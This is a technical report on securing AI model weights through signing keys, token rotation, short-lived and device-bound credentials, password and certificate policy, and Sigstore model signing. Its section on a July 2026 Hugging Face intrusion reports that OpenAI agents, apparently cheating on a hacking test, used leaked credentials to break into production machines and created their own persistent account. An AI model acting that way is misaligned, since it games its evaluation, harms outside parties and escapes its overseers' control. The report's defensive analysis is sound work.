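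Microsoft suspects the theft is connected to the 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, though it has no direct evidence. That intrusion began with an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. The engineer's device was probably already compromised when Microsoft gave them corporate credentials. If Storm-0558 stole the key then, either schedule in the table would have made it useless a year before the known attacks.

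But a group with a key that was about to expire would probably have used it sooner. If it had stolen a key in mid-2021, it could have read personal email at once, but enterprise email only after the mail systems adopted the shared key service in 2022. That would have left it at most about three months to read enterprise email before the key expired in April. Rotation might not have prevented the intrusion, then, but it would have shortened it and limited the number of enterprise victims.

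If the crash-dump theory is right, retiring the 2016 key in March 2021 as planned might have kept it out of the April dump, but the dump could then have contained the replacement key.

The evidence for rotation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the check on account types, which would have protected the enterprise victims no matter when the key was stolen. Checking tokens against a record of those the identity service issued would have done the same, because a forged token isn't in that record.

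### What the board recommended and what Microsoft changed

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends eight technical practices for cloud providers and notes that at least one major provider already uses each of them. Google, for example, records many of its tokens in a database and rotates keys automatically where it can. Amazon and Oracle rely on customer-specific keys that sign individual requests.

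| Practice | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Check tokens against a record of issued tokens | Microsoft's services reject forged tokens |
| Rotate keys automatically, for example monthly | A stolen key works for about a month at most |
| Use separate keys for each customer | One stolen key exposes one customer |
| Bind tokens to a request or network session | Stops reuse of copied tokens, but a thief with the signing key may be able to forge bound ones |
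| Use the same checking software everywhere | Engineers can enforce account types in one place |
| Store keys in isolated systems | The key is harder to copy |
| Link all tokens from one login in the logs | Investigators can trace an intruder sooner |
| Put secret markers in genuine tokens | A forgery without the marker raises an alarm |

The board also wants providers to log all access to signing keys and keep those logs while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward. For the 2016 key, that would have meant keeping records going back seven years. The board wants customers to get logs of access to their data at no extra cost, and providers to keep those logs for at least six months.

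Microsoft moved its consumer and enterprise signing keys into HSMs with automatic rotation in September 2024, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had done the same for about 95 percent of its enterprise signing machines.

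These changes belong to Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. The latest update, *Securing our future* (2026), gives no new figure for signing keys. It reports 98.7 percent isolation of credentials across security boundaries and more than 350 methods of detecting attacks, which now look more for unusual behaviour than for known signatures. Microsoft also aims to move its critical products to quantum-resistant algorithms by 2029. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target and three more are close. All these figures are Microsoft's own. The board had asked a US government agency to check the major providers' practices every year and publish the results.

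### Login keys at an AI laboratory

A thief with the signing key for an AI laboratory's login system could use it to copy the weights. About 40 days passed between Storm-0558's first known access and Microsoft's first block on the key. In that time, a thief could take 4.3 TB under the example cap of 10 megabits per second, which is more than two copies of a 2 TB model. Under RAND's limit of 50 GB a month, the thief could take about 66 GB.

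A forged token could also defeat controls that seem independent of the login system. If two employees approve a copy of the weights by logging in to a website, a thief with the signing key can impersonate both. The thief could also get around RAND's rule that employees confirm their login with a physical device every 60 seconds, if the storage service relies on a token as proof of the confirmation. To prevent this, the storage or approval service should check a signature from each person's device directly, so that a thief would need those devices as well as the signing key.

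The laboratory should give its weight store a separate signing key and make the store reject tokens signed with any other key, including the one for office email. Few services need to trust the store's key, so this is easier for a laboratory than for Microsoft, and monthly rotation is realistic. If 100 people and programs each receive 50 tokens a day, the laboratory has to record only 5,000 tokens a day, and the store can check each one against that record before it releases any weights.

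Many companies rent their login system from an outside provider. A laboratory that does so can't rotate the provider's signing key or inspect its key logs, and the board notes that outside services can't check tokens against a provider's internal records. The laboratory can therefore run its own small token service for the weight store and require a device key it registered itself. A thief who steals the provider's signing key could still read the staff's email but would need another credential to reach the weights.

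## Access tokens exposed at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Storm-0558 needed a signing key to forge its tokens, but a thief who finds a working token on a public page can use it without a key. In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers accidentally published such a token while sharing open-source image-recognition models on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The download link they gave readers, which led to Microsoft's cloud storage, contained a token that opened the entire storage account.

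According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 TB of private data when Wiz found the link in June 2023. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. The token also let anyone delete or overwrite files. The models were in a format that can run code when a program loads it, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in them for other researchers to download. Microsoft (2023) said the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. Neither company mentions unreleased model weights among the exposed files.

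### A storage token valid until 2051

The token was a shared access signature, a link that carries its own permissions. Each storage account in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has a secret account key A. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do and when it expires. Software on the creator's own computer then signs those choices:

$$s = \mathrm{MAC}_A(\text{files}, \text{permissions}, \text{expiry})$$

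Here MAC is a checksum that only someone with A can compute. When a program presents the token, the storage service recomputes s and compares the two values. It doesn't need a list of issued tokens, and Azure doesn't keep one. Administrators can see a token of this type only when someone uses it, and only if they have switched on logging for that account. To cancel one, they have to replace A, which also disables every other token signed with it.

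The original token expired as intended on October 5, 2021, but the next day someone updated the link with a token valid until October 6, 2051. Wiz reported the link on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later, nearly three years after the researchers first published the link.

The second token still worked in June 2023, so in the previous 20 months Microsoft can't have replaced the account key that signed it. Replacing the key every 90 days would have disabled the token by early January 2022, whatever its expiry date. The researchers might then have published another one, as they did in 2021. Microsoft's scanner had also found the link, but the company wrongly dismissed it as a false positive.

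Microsoft now recommends that these tokens last an hour or less, which is too short for a link on a public page. Wiz suggests that companies keep the files they share with outsiders in a separate storage account, so that a mistake exposes only those files.

### Leaks at Hugging Face and other AI companies

Hugging Face also runs Spaces, a service where users build and run applications that use AI models. These applications often need tokens for other services, which Spaces stores as secrets. In May 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported that someone had gained unauthorized access to Spaces and might have read some of the secrets. The company revoked "a number of" its own tokens and advised users to replace their keys and tokens. It didn't say how many secrets or users were affected, how long the intruder had access, or whether any token opened a private model.

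It removed tokens that belonged to an entire organization, which made it easier to trace who had used a token. It also made fine-grained tokens, whose permissions the user can limit, the default.

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Researchers searched the companies' current files on GitHub, along with old versions of code, deleted copies and logs of automated jobs. They also checked employees' personal accounts and looked for types of AI-service keys that common scanners miss. They excluded the few companies with no GitHub presence and found verified leaks at 65 percent of the rest. Wiz sells software that finds such leaks, and it doesn't explain how it verified the ones it reported.

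In at least one of these leaks, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a company's code gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' keys at the same company exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz doesn't name the company or say how valuable the models were, how old the token was or whether anyone else had used it.

Nearly half of Wiz's warnings to the companies never arrived or got no reply. If nobody acts on a warning, a leaked token keeps working until it expires, and many tokens have no expiry date.

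### How long leaked secrets keep working

The largest measurements come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding and managing secrets and so has a commercial interest in showing that leaks are a serious problem. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. About 1.3 million of them were for AI services.

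GitGuardian tests whether a secret still works by checking it against the service that issued it. The company retested a set of secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and just over 64 percent in January 2026. At that rate, about 9 percent of the remaining secrets stop working each year, and half of those remaining would stop working in roughly eight years.

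Secrets leaked more recently are somewhat more likely to still work. GitGuardian reports that 66 percent of secrets leaked in 2023 were still valid, compared with 70 percent for 2024 and 77 percent for 2025. If these groups are comparable, most owners who replace a leaked secret do so within the first year.

GitGuardian's 64 percent figure shows that owners often fail to revoke a secret even when anyone can find it, but it isn't the share of all leaked secrets that are dangerous after three or four years. The sample excludes secrets that had already stopped working when GitGuardian first checked them, and GitGuardian can't test secrets for services it has no way to query. It also estimates that about 10 percent of working secrets are low-risk, such as those that open only a test system. It doesn't give the number of secrets in the sample.

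Leaked secrets seem much less likely to stay valid if they have a built-in expiry date. In a joint study, GitGuardian and Google collected a million leaked private keys and matched about 45,000 of them to certificates that browsers trust. Around half of those keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025. That is about 12 percent, compared with 64 percent of the secrets from 2022. The comparison is rough because the keys leaked at different times, but automatic expiry is the most likely explanation for the difference.

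Owners may leave a secret in place because they don't know what will break if they replace it. GitGuardian also analysed data from an attack in which malicious software collected secrets from 6,943 machines. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. To replace a secret, the owner has to update every program that uses a copy, and some of those programs may be on other machines.

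Secrets also end up in AI training data. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents used credentials of this kind to attack Hugging Face. According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions.

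On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, according to OpenAI's technical report. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and shared the credentials with other agents. The agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to steal credentials for the company's production systems. They ran code on 41 production machines, gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's summary of the damage doesn't list private models.

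Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruder accessed several credentials used by its services. The published dates allow only rough limits on how long each set kept working after the theft:

| Credentials | First known misuse | Revoked | Age at theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | July 10 | Apparently by July 20 | Not given |
| Hugging Face production credentials | July 11 | By July 16 | Not given |
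| Administrator credentials inside OpenAI | June 26 | July 5 | None, because the agents created them |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had revoked the affected credentials, but didn't give the time of each revocation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that they were already revoked.

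The credentials inside OpenAI worked for nine days. The agents had obtained administrator access to an internal software service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff linked the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the service failed, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By then the agents had created their own permanent user account. If OpenAI had only replaced the stolen credentials, the agents could have used that account to get back in.

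### Attack speed and rotation intervals

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on July 11, the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds. The blogger Dubach notes that the agents ran their first command with full control of an outside machine 93 minutes after the first recovered action. They then spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's production systems.

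Suppose a company replaces a credential every T hours, and a thief steals it at a random time and needs A hours to use it. If A is shorter than T, the chance that the credential lasts long enough is

$$1 - \frac{A}{T}$$

| Time needed | Replaced every 90 days | Replaced daily | Replaced hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds (one action) | Almost 100 percent | Almost 100 percent | 99.7 percent |
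| 93 minutes | 99.9 percent | 94 percent | 0 percent |
| 2.5 days | 97 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

Replacing credentials every 90 days would almost never interrupt an attack this fast. Replacing them hourly would stop an agent that needed one credential for the entire attack, but these agents used one credential to obtain another. A credential stolen at a random point in its hour has 30 minutes left on average, which is enough for about 160 actions at the pace of July 11, and a single action may be enough to read the next credential.

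Hourly expiry is much more useful against tokens left in a public file. If the 14 credentials had been valid for only an hour, they would probably have expired long before an agent found them.

Hourly expiry also helps once an intruder has lost access to the machines, because stolen credentials stop working within the hour even if nobody revokes them. The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, when fewer staff may be available to revoke credentials.

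### Short-lived credentials for verified programs

People can't replace credentials by hand every hour, so software has to do it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials and narrow permissions as defences against AI intruders too. GitGuardian recommends systems based on SPIFFE, a framework for giving each program its own identity. In a weight store, such a system could work like this:

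1. An administrator records which program may read which model, and on which machines.
2. When a machine starts, it proves its identity to the issuing system, for example with a key in its hardware.
3. The program that runs the model asks a small helper program on the same machine for a credential.
4. The helper checks with the operating system which program is asking, and the issuing system compares the answer with the administrator's record.
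5. The issuing system signs a credential that names the program and expires in an hour.
6. The program presents it to the weight store, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the program's permissions.
7. The helper obtains a new credential before the old one expires.

The company no longer needs a permanent password in the program's code or settings, so it has none to publish by accident. But an intruder who controls the program can use its credentials, including each new one. An intruder with full control of the machine can also mislead the helper and impersonate any program approved to run there. OpenAI's agents had full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines.

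Relying on short-lived credentials makes the issuing system a possible cause of outages. If credentials last an hour and programs renew them after 30 minutes, some programs will lose access once the issuing system has been down for 30 minutes, and all of them will after an hour. The company therefore needs several copies of the issuing system and must protect each one from attack.

### Narrow permissions

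A stolen token lets a thief do only what its permissions allow. To narrow a token's permissions, a company can list the files and operations a program needs, grant only those, and use access logs to find and remove permissions the program never uses. If the token that Wiz found had covered only one private model, the leak would have exposed that model instead of about 1,000. If the 14 users' tokens had been read-only, the agents couldn't have used them to upload files to Hugging Face.

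Companies should pay particular attention to tokens that let the holder create new tokens or change access rules. Anyone who steals one can grant themselves more access, even if the original token covers few files.

Like dual authorization, narrow permissions do little to protect the weights on the server that runs the model, because that server has to read all of them. The company has to rely on other controls there, such as a cap on outgoing data.

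### Tokens tied to a device key

To make a copied bearer token useless, a company can tie each token to a private key that stays on one device. The internet standard DPoP works in roughly this way:

1. The device creates a private key x and a public key y, ideally in a chip that never releases x.
2. When the user or program logs in, the device proves that it has x. The issuing system puts a fingerprint of y in the token and signs the token.
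3. For each request, the device uses x to sign the web address, the time and a number it has not used before.
4. The service checks the issuing system's signature on the token, matches y to the fingerprint, and uses y to check the device's signature.

If the fingerprint is the hash H(y) and the token is t, the device sends

$$t, \quad y, \quad \mathrm{Sign}_x(\text{address}, \text{time}, \text{number}, H(t))$$

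A thief who finds the token t in a public file can't produce the device signature without the key x. Copying an earlier request doesn't work either, because the service rejects any request with an old time or a repeated number. The company must also make every service refuse the token without a device signature, or the thief can use a service that accepts the token alone.

If the device keeps x in an ordinary file, a thief may copy x along with the token. Storing x in a chip prevents that, but an intruder who controls the device can still use the chip to sign requests. The agents could have done this on the Hugging Face machines they controlled, although they couldn't have used the tokens from anywhere else.

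The remedies would have had different effects on the leaks described above:

| Exposed credential | If it lasted one hour | If tied to a device key |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link | The download page would have stopped working | Unsuitable for a public link |
| Token for about 1,000 private models | Probably expired before Wiz found it | A copy alone would not have worked |
| 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | Probably expired before the agents found them | Copies alone would not have worked |
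| Hugging Face production credentials | Little protection while the agents controlled the machines | Usable only from machines the agents controlled |

### Theft of the issuing system

An intruder who steals the issuing system's signing key can get around all three remedies. They can sign a new hourly token whenever they need one, give it any permissions the system can grant, and tie it to a key on their own device. If the company replaces the signing key every 30 days, the stolen key works for 15 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a stolen hourly token.

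A hardware security module (HSM) prevents an intruder from copying the signing key, but an intruder who controls the issuing server can still misuse it. An intruder with an administrator's credential may not need the server, because they can add their own program to the list of those allowed to read the weights. The company can require two people to approve changes to that list, as RAND requires for sensitive code.

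A laboratory that rents its login system should keep a separate register of device keys in its weight store. The store would then reject a token tied to an unknown device, even if the token was correctly signed. The laboratory would have to update the register whenever it replaced a machine.

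## Forced expiry of passwords and web certificates

A laboratory that issues tokens that expire after an hour still has longer-lived credentials, such as engineers' passwords and servers' certificates. In April 2025, certificate issuers and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47. But in July, NIST told services not to make users change their passwords on a schedule.

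### NIST's password rule

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) state that services "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". A service must still force a change if there is evidence that a password "has been compromised". The previous revision used "SHOULD NOT", which in NIST's usage is advice, so the new wording turns a recommendation into a requirement for following the standard.

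NIST explained its reasons in an FAQ on the previous revision. People pick weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and when the time comes they make a small edit, such as raising a number by one. A thief who knows the old password can try the same edits.

NIST relies on password length and limits on guessing instead of expiry. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only credential, or 8 if the user also needs a second one. The service must reject common and previously leaked passwords and limit failed attempts. RAND's example for SL2 is a 60-bit password replaced every several months. The replacement schedule conflicts with the new rule, but a company can drop it and keep the 60 bits. A password manager reaches 60 bits with 10 random keyboard characters and 128 bits with 20.

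### How well an old password predicts the next

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured how often a thief could guess a new password from an old one. The University of North Carolina, where passwords expired every three months, gave them 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the order people had used them. The researchers recovered 31,075 of the passwords and kept the 7,752 accounts in which they had recovered at least one password other than the last.

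Their attack applies small edits to the old password. One set contained 534 edits, such as capitalizing a letter, moving a block of digits or changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2", and the program applied up to three in a row. The researchers trained the program on four fifths of the accounts to order the edits, starting with the one that explained the most password changes, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

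| Attack | All accounts tested | Accounts whose owner had made such edits before |
|---|---|---|
| About four guesses at a login page | 17 percent broken | 39 percent broken |
| Unlimited guesses on the thief's own computer, under 3 seconds on average | 41 percent broken | 63 percent broken |

Strong passwords were not reliably safer. Ranked by password strength, 54 percent of accounts in the weakest fifth fell to the unlimited attack, compared with 22 percent in the next-weakest fifth and 40 percent in the strongest fifth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard to invent one good password may not want to invent another.

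The sample leaves out accounts whose passwords resisted cracking, and their owners may have been less predictable. Even if the attack had failed on every account left out, it would have broken 31 percent of the original 10,374 accounts. A longer list of edits would presumably have broken more. The researchers couldn't test NIST's other claim, that expiry leads people to choose weaker passwords in the first place, because they had no similar system without expiry for comparison.

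Expiry stopped this attack on more than half of the accounts. Zhang and colleagues still thought it might be right to abolish expiry, and perhaps replace it with a requirement for much stronger passwords.

### What expiry gains against guessing

Organizations also adopted expiry to stop thieves who have no old password and must guess. Chiasson and van Oorschot, in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies* (2015), found that it gains little there either. Random passwords show why. Suppose a thief can try every possible password once in a year. If the password never changes, the thief is certain to find it. If it changes at the end of each of m equal periods, the thief can try only 1/m of the possibilities in each, and the chance of finding at least one password in use is

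$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m$$

A thief who can try every possible password in a year has a 68 percent chance of guessing the right one in that time if it changes quarterly, and 63 percent if it changes daily. No schedule brings the chance below 63 percent, but adding one random character to the password cuts it to about 1 percent. Against a slower thief, who can try only 1 percent of the possibilities in a year, quarterly changes lower the chance from 1 percent to 0.996 percent.

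Expiry works better against a thief who has copied a file of hashed passwords, but the thief can still guess a new password by trying variations of any expired one he recovers from the file.

### The 47-day schedule

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular web address. The server proves its identity with the matching private key, so a thief who copies that key and can redirect traffic can impersonate the site until browsers stop accepting the certificate.

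The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and software makers, passed *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. The ballot took effect on May 16, 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025), but the first cut to maximum certificate lifetimes came ten months later.

| Certificate issued | Maximum life | Renewals a year for 1,000 certificates |
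|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | About 920 |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | About 1,830 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 3,650 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | About 7,770 |

PKI Solutions' *CA/Browser Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025* (2025) quotes the last step, under which certificates "must not have a Validity Period greater than 47 days". The ballot also cuts how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the web address, from 398 days to 10.

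The limit in force in October 2026 is 200 days. The issuer DigiCert stopped selling 397-day certificates early, on February 24, according to its *Industry says goodbye to 397-day maximum validity public TLS and QWAC certificates*. Stanford University tells its staff that older certificates keep working, so a 398-day certificate issued on March 14, 2026 is valid until mid-April 2027.

Certificates for signing software have changed less. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), which Microsoft staff proposed, cut their maximum life from 39 months to 460 days for certificates issued on or after March 1, 2026. This is about 15 months, near the short end of the one to three years that NIST suggests for a private signature key. The rule covers certificates that the public's computers trust by default, so a laboratory that signs programs only for its own servers can choose another period.

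### The case for short certificates

The main security argument for shorter certificate lifetimes is that revocation on the web often fails. To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a browser may have to contact another server, which takes time and sometimes gets no answer. If the browser gives up and connects anyway, the revocation has no effect. The CA/Browser Forum adds that issuers don't always revoke on time, even where its rules give them 24 hours. A browser can check an expiry date against its own clock, without contacting a server. If nobody revokes the certificate for a stolen key, cutting the certificate's life from 398 days to 47 reduces the average time the thief can use the key from 199 days to 23.5.

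Certificates also go out of date, even when nothing has been stolen. When a web address changes hands, its former owner may still hold a valid certificate for it and could use it to impersonate the new owner. More frequent checks shorten the time this is possible and limit the damage when an issuer has made a mistake.

For a company guarding weights, better automation may matter as much as the other benefits, though the forum calls it secondary. Software that renews certificates every month can also replace them in an emergency or switch them to a new algorithm at short notice.

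### Missed renewals and reused keys

More renewals mean more chances to miss one. If staff renew 1,000 certificates by hand and get 0.5 percent of renewals wrong, a 398-day life leads to about 5 outages a year and a 47-day life to about 39. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained from the vote, called the step from 100 to 47 days "too drastic" in a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. TWCA feared that sites without automation would give up encrypted connections.

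Software can renew a certificate early enough to leave time for repairs. If it starts on day 31 of a 47-day certificate, it has 16 days to retry. It must also alert someone, because retrying won't fix a wrong setting. Encryption Consulting describes another failure, in which the software obtains the new certificate but never installs it. The remedy is to connect to the server after each renewal and check which certificate it presents. TWCA's concern is harder to answer for small websites. The forum's reply is essentially that the gradual schedule leaves time to adapt or change course. A laboratory can avoid the problem inside its own network by making the weight store refuse unencrypted connections.

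A more serious objection is that owners can reuse the private key. The ballot limits the life of the certificate, but an owner can renew by asking the issuer to sign the same public key with new dates. A thief who copied the private key in January can then use it with the certificate issued in March, which the server sends to every visitor. Frequent renewal with the same key corrects outdated information in the certificate, but it doesn't stop the thief. The company should therefore configure its renewal software to create a new key each time, which takes a computer at most seconds. It can confirm that the key changed by comparing the public keys in successive certificates.

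### When scheduled rotation helps

NIST and the forum disagree less than it seems. When a password expires, a person often makes the next one out of the old one, whereas a computer can generate a new key that has no connection with the last. The earlier average of P + T/2, for an intruder who stays P days and a credential replaced every T days, assumed independent credentials and immediate removal of the old one. Let G be how long systems go on accepting an old credential after its replacement, and q the chance that a thief can work out the next credential from the last. The average then becomes about

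$$P + \frac{T}{2} + \frac{qT}{1-q} + G$$

The third term adds up the chances of surviving one replacement, two replacements and so on. For independent keys, q is practically zero, so a thief keeps access for an average of 45 days on a 90-day schedule if P and G are zero. For passwords like those at North Carolina, q rises after the first success because the thief has learned that the owner makes small edits. If q is 17 percent for the first change and 39 percent afterwards, a thief guessing at the login page keeps access for about 70 days on average. With unlimited guesses, the rates are 41 and 63 percent and the average is about 145 days.

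Scheduled rotation therefore works best when the new credential is independent of the old one, systems stop accepting the old one, and the thief can no longer access the place where new ones arrive. Microsoft did not meet the second condition with its 2016 signing key, which servers still accepted more than 800 days after its certificate expired. Automatic delivery also matters, because without it a short T leads to more mistakes.

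| Credential that can reach weights | Is the new one independent? | Is delivery automatic? | Replace on a schedule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's password | Often not | No | No, only after signs of theft |
| Hardware login key | Yes | No | Rarely; mainly after loss or departure |
| Service account key | Yes | It can be | Yes, at short intervals |
| Internal certificate | Yes, if renewal creates a new key | Yes | Yes, daily or more often |

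**Engineer's password.** Under NIST's rule against forced expiry, a password stolen without anyone noticing can work indefinitely. The rule is safe for a weight store only if the password alone doesn't open it. At the highest of its three assurance levels, NIST requires a login method that fake websites can't capture, based on a private key that can't leave its device, so a thief with only the password can't log in. A login at that level may last no more than 12 hours and should end after 15 minutes without activity.

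A hardware login key generates its own private key, so a thief normally has to take the device, and its owner is likely to notice. Scheduled replacement therefore adds little protection against theft, and it gives an impostor more chances to register their own device by posing as an employee with a new one. NIST's separate guideline on key management suggests a lifetime of one to two years for a private authentication key. If the device allows it, an engineer can meet that by generating a new key on the same device and registering its public half. The laboratory should forbid login keys that synchronize between devices, as NIST does at its highest level, because synchronizing requires a private key that can be copied.

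**Service account key.** A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, and its key often sits in a file that several machines share. Software can generate a random replacement and deliver it to each machine, so this key benefits most from scheduled replacement. But if the company replaces the key every week and leaves the old one active for another week in case a program still needs it, a stolen key works for 10.5 days on average. Deleting the old key within an hour cuts that to about 3.5 days. The company can use its access logs to find programs that still use the old key and fix them before the next change. If the platform can issue hourly credentials instead, the company should delete the permanent key.

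**Internal certificates.** The 47-day schedule applies only to certificates "intended to be used for authenticating servers accessible through the Internet". The certificate that a server presents to the weight store inside a private network could therefore last ten years without breaking the schedule. A laboratory that runs its own issuing system can also issue certificates that last far less than 47 days, since it controls both the servers and the store. If certificates last 24 hours and servers renew them after 8, engineers have 16 hours to repair a broken issuing system before any server loses access to the weights.

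## Signing model files with short-lived certificates

A server's certificate only has to work while the server connects to the weight store, so it can expire within a day. But a company may need to check the signature on a model file years after the file was signed. Companies traditionally handle this by guarding one signing key for years. Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, instead gives each signer a certificate that expires after ten minutes, and the signature stays valid for years.

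### What a signature on weights protects

A signature on a model shows that whoever held a particular key signed those exact files, and that nobody has altered or replaced them since. It doesn't keep the weights secret, and a thief who copies them can delete the signature and run them. If someone tampers with a model before the company signs it, the signature will be valid for the tampered version. Sharif points out in a proposal to the IETF, an internet standards body, that Sigstore's signatures also don't cover a model's outputs or training data.

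Signatures can still help keep weights secret. Some model file formats can run code when loaded, including the one used for the models Microsoft's researchers shared in 2020. If a laboratory uses such a format, an intruder who can write to its storage could replace a model with one that runs the intruder's code, then use the server's credentials to read other models. A server that checks the signature before loading the file would reject the replacement.

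A checksum can detect accidental damage, but an intruder who can replace a file can often replace the checksum next to it. The intruder would need the private key to produce a valid new signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* therefore describes signature checks as an addition to the checksums that the company's software already verifies.

### How Sigstore signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a project called OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free program that signs models of any format or size. With Sigstore, it works roughly like this:

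1. The program computes a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It creates a new private key x and public key y.
3. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a token that contains their email address.
4. Sigstore's certificate service checks the token and confirms that the signer has x. It then issues a certificate that ties y to the email address for ten minutes.
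5. The program signs the manifest with x and discards x.
6. A trusted service signs a timestamp that shows when the signature existed.
7. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
8. The program saves the signature, certificate, timestamp and proof of the log entry in one small file.

If the model has files F₁ to Fₙ and H is the hash function, the manifest m and signature s are

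$$m = \big(H(F_1), \ldots, H(F_n)\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_x(m)$$

Changing a single weight changes the hash of its file, so the file no longer matches the manifest. Hashing 2 TB at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, which is longer than the certificate lasts, so the program finishes hashing before it requests the certificate. Signing the short manifest then takes less than a second.

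The log arranges its entries in a tree by hashing neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains at the top. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof is less than 1 KB. Changing an old entry would change the top hash, so anyone who had saved an earlier top hash could detect the change.

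### Why the signature outlives the certificate

To verify a model years later, the program hashes the files again, compares the hashes with the manifest and checks the signature, as OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* explains. The program also checks the proof that the signature is in the log. The user has to specify the expected identity and login provider, as in the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, because otherwise the program would accept a valid signature from anyone with an email account.

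By then the certificate has expired, but the program checks only whether it was valid at the time of signing. Suppose a certificate was valid from 14:00 to 14:10 on March 3, 2026, and the timestamp shows 14:01. The signature will still pass in 2031. If a thief finds x in an old backup in 2027, they can sign a different model with it, but the timestamp service will record a time in 2027, and the program will reject the signature.

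Without a trusted timestamp, someone who stole a signing key after its certificate expired could claim to have signed the model while the certificate was still valid. The timestamp service's key needs long-term protection because a thief who also had that key could backdate signatures.

Timestamps are also useful with a long-lived signing key. If a company learns that a thief copied its key on June 1, it can use them to reject signatures made from that day on and keep accepting earlier ones. Without timestamps, it has to reject every signature made with the key and re-sign all its models.

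### Which companies sign models

NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, and says each signature covers a manifest with a hash of every file. According to Blockchain.News, the company has signed its models with a private key since March 2025, and users check the signatures against a public certificate. This suggests that NVIDIA uses a conventional signing key instead of Sigstore's ten-minute certificates. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the company has since adopted the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

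IBM signs its Granite models under a company email identity but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reported that Google was working on a prototype. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025.

NVIDIA and IBM sign the models they publish so that outsiders can check that a download is genuine. A laboratory with unreleased models needs signatures that its own servers can check, and it may not want outsiders to know the models exist. OpenSSF uses the same hashing and signature format for Sigstore and for ordinary key pairs, so the laboratory can choose either.

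### Sigstore or a key in an HSM

With Sigstore, the laboratory has no long-lived signing key to lose. If a thief copies a three-year key at a random time and nobody notices, the thief can sign files for 18 months on average. A stolen Sigstore key is useful for ten minutes at most. Sigstore's public log also lets the laboratory look for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

However, a thief can obtain a new certificate at any time by taking over a signer's account or by stealing the identity provider's signing key, as Storm-0558 stole Microsoft's. The log would contain the thief's signatures, but this helps only if the laboratory checks it regularly.

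A conventional key in an HSM doesn't depend on outside services. Under the SL5 draft, weights sit on a network with no outside connection, so a signer there couldn't log in to Sigstore. Servers on such a network could still verify Sigstore signatures if staff brought in the current list of Sigstore's public keys.

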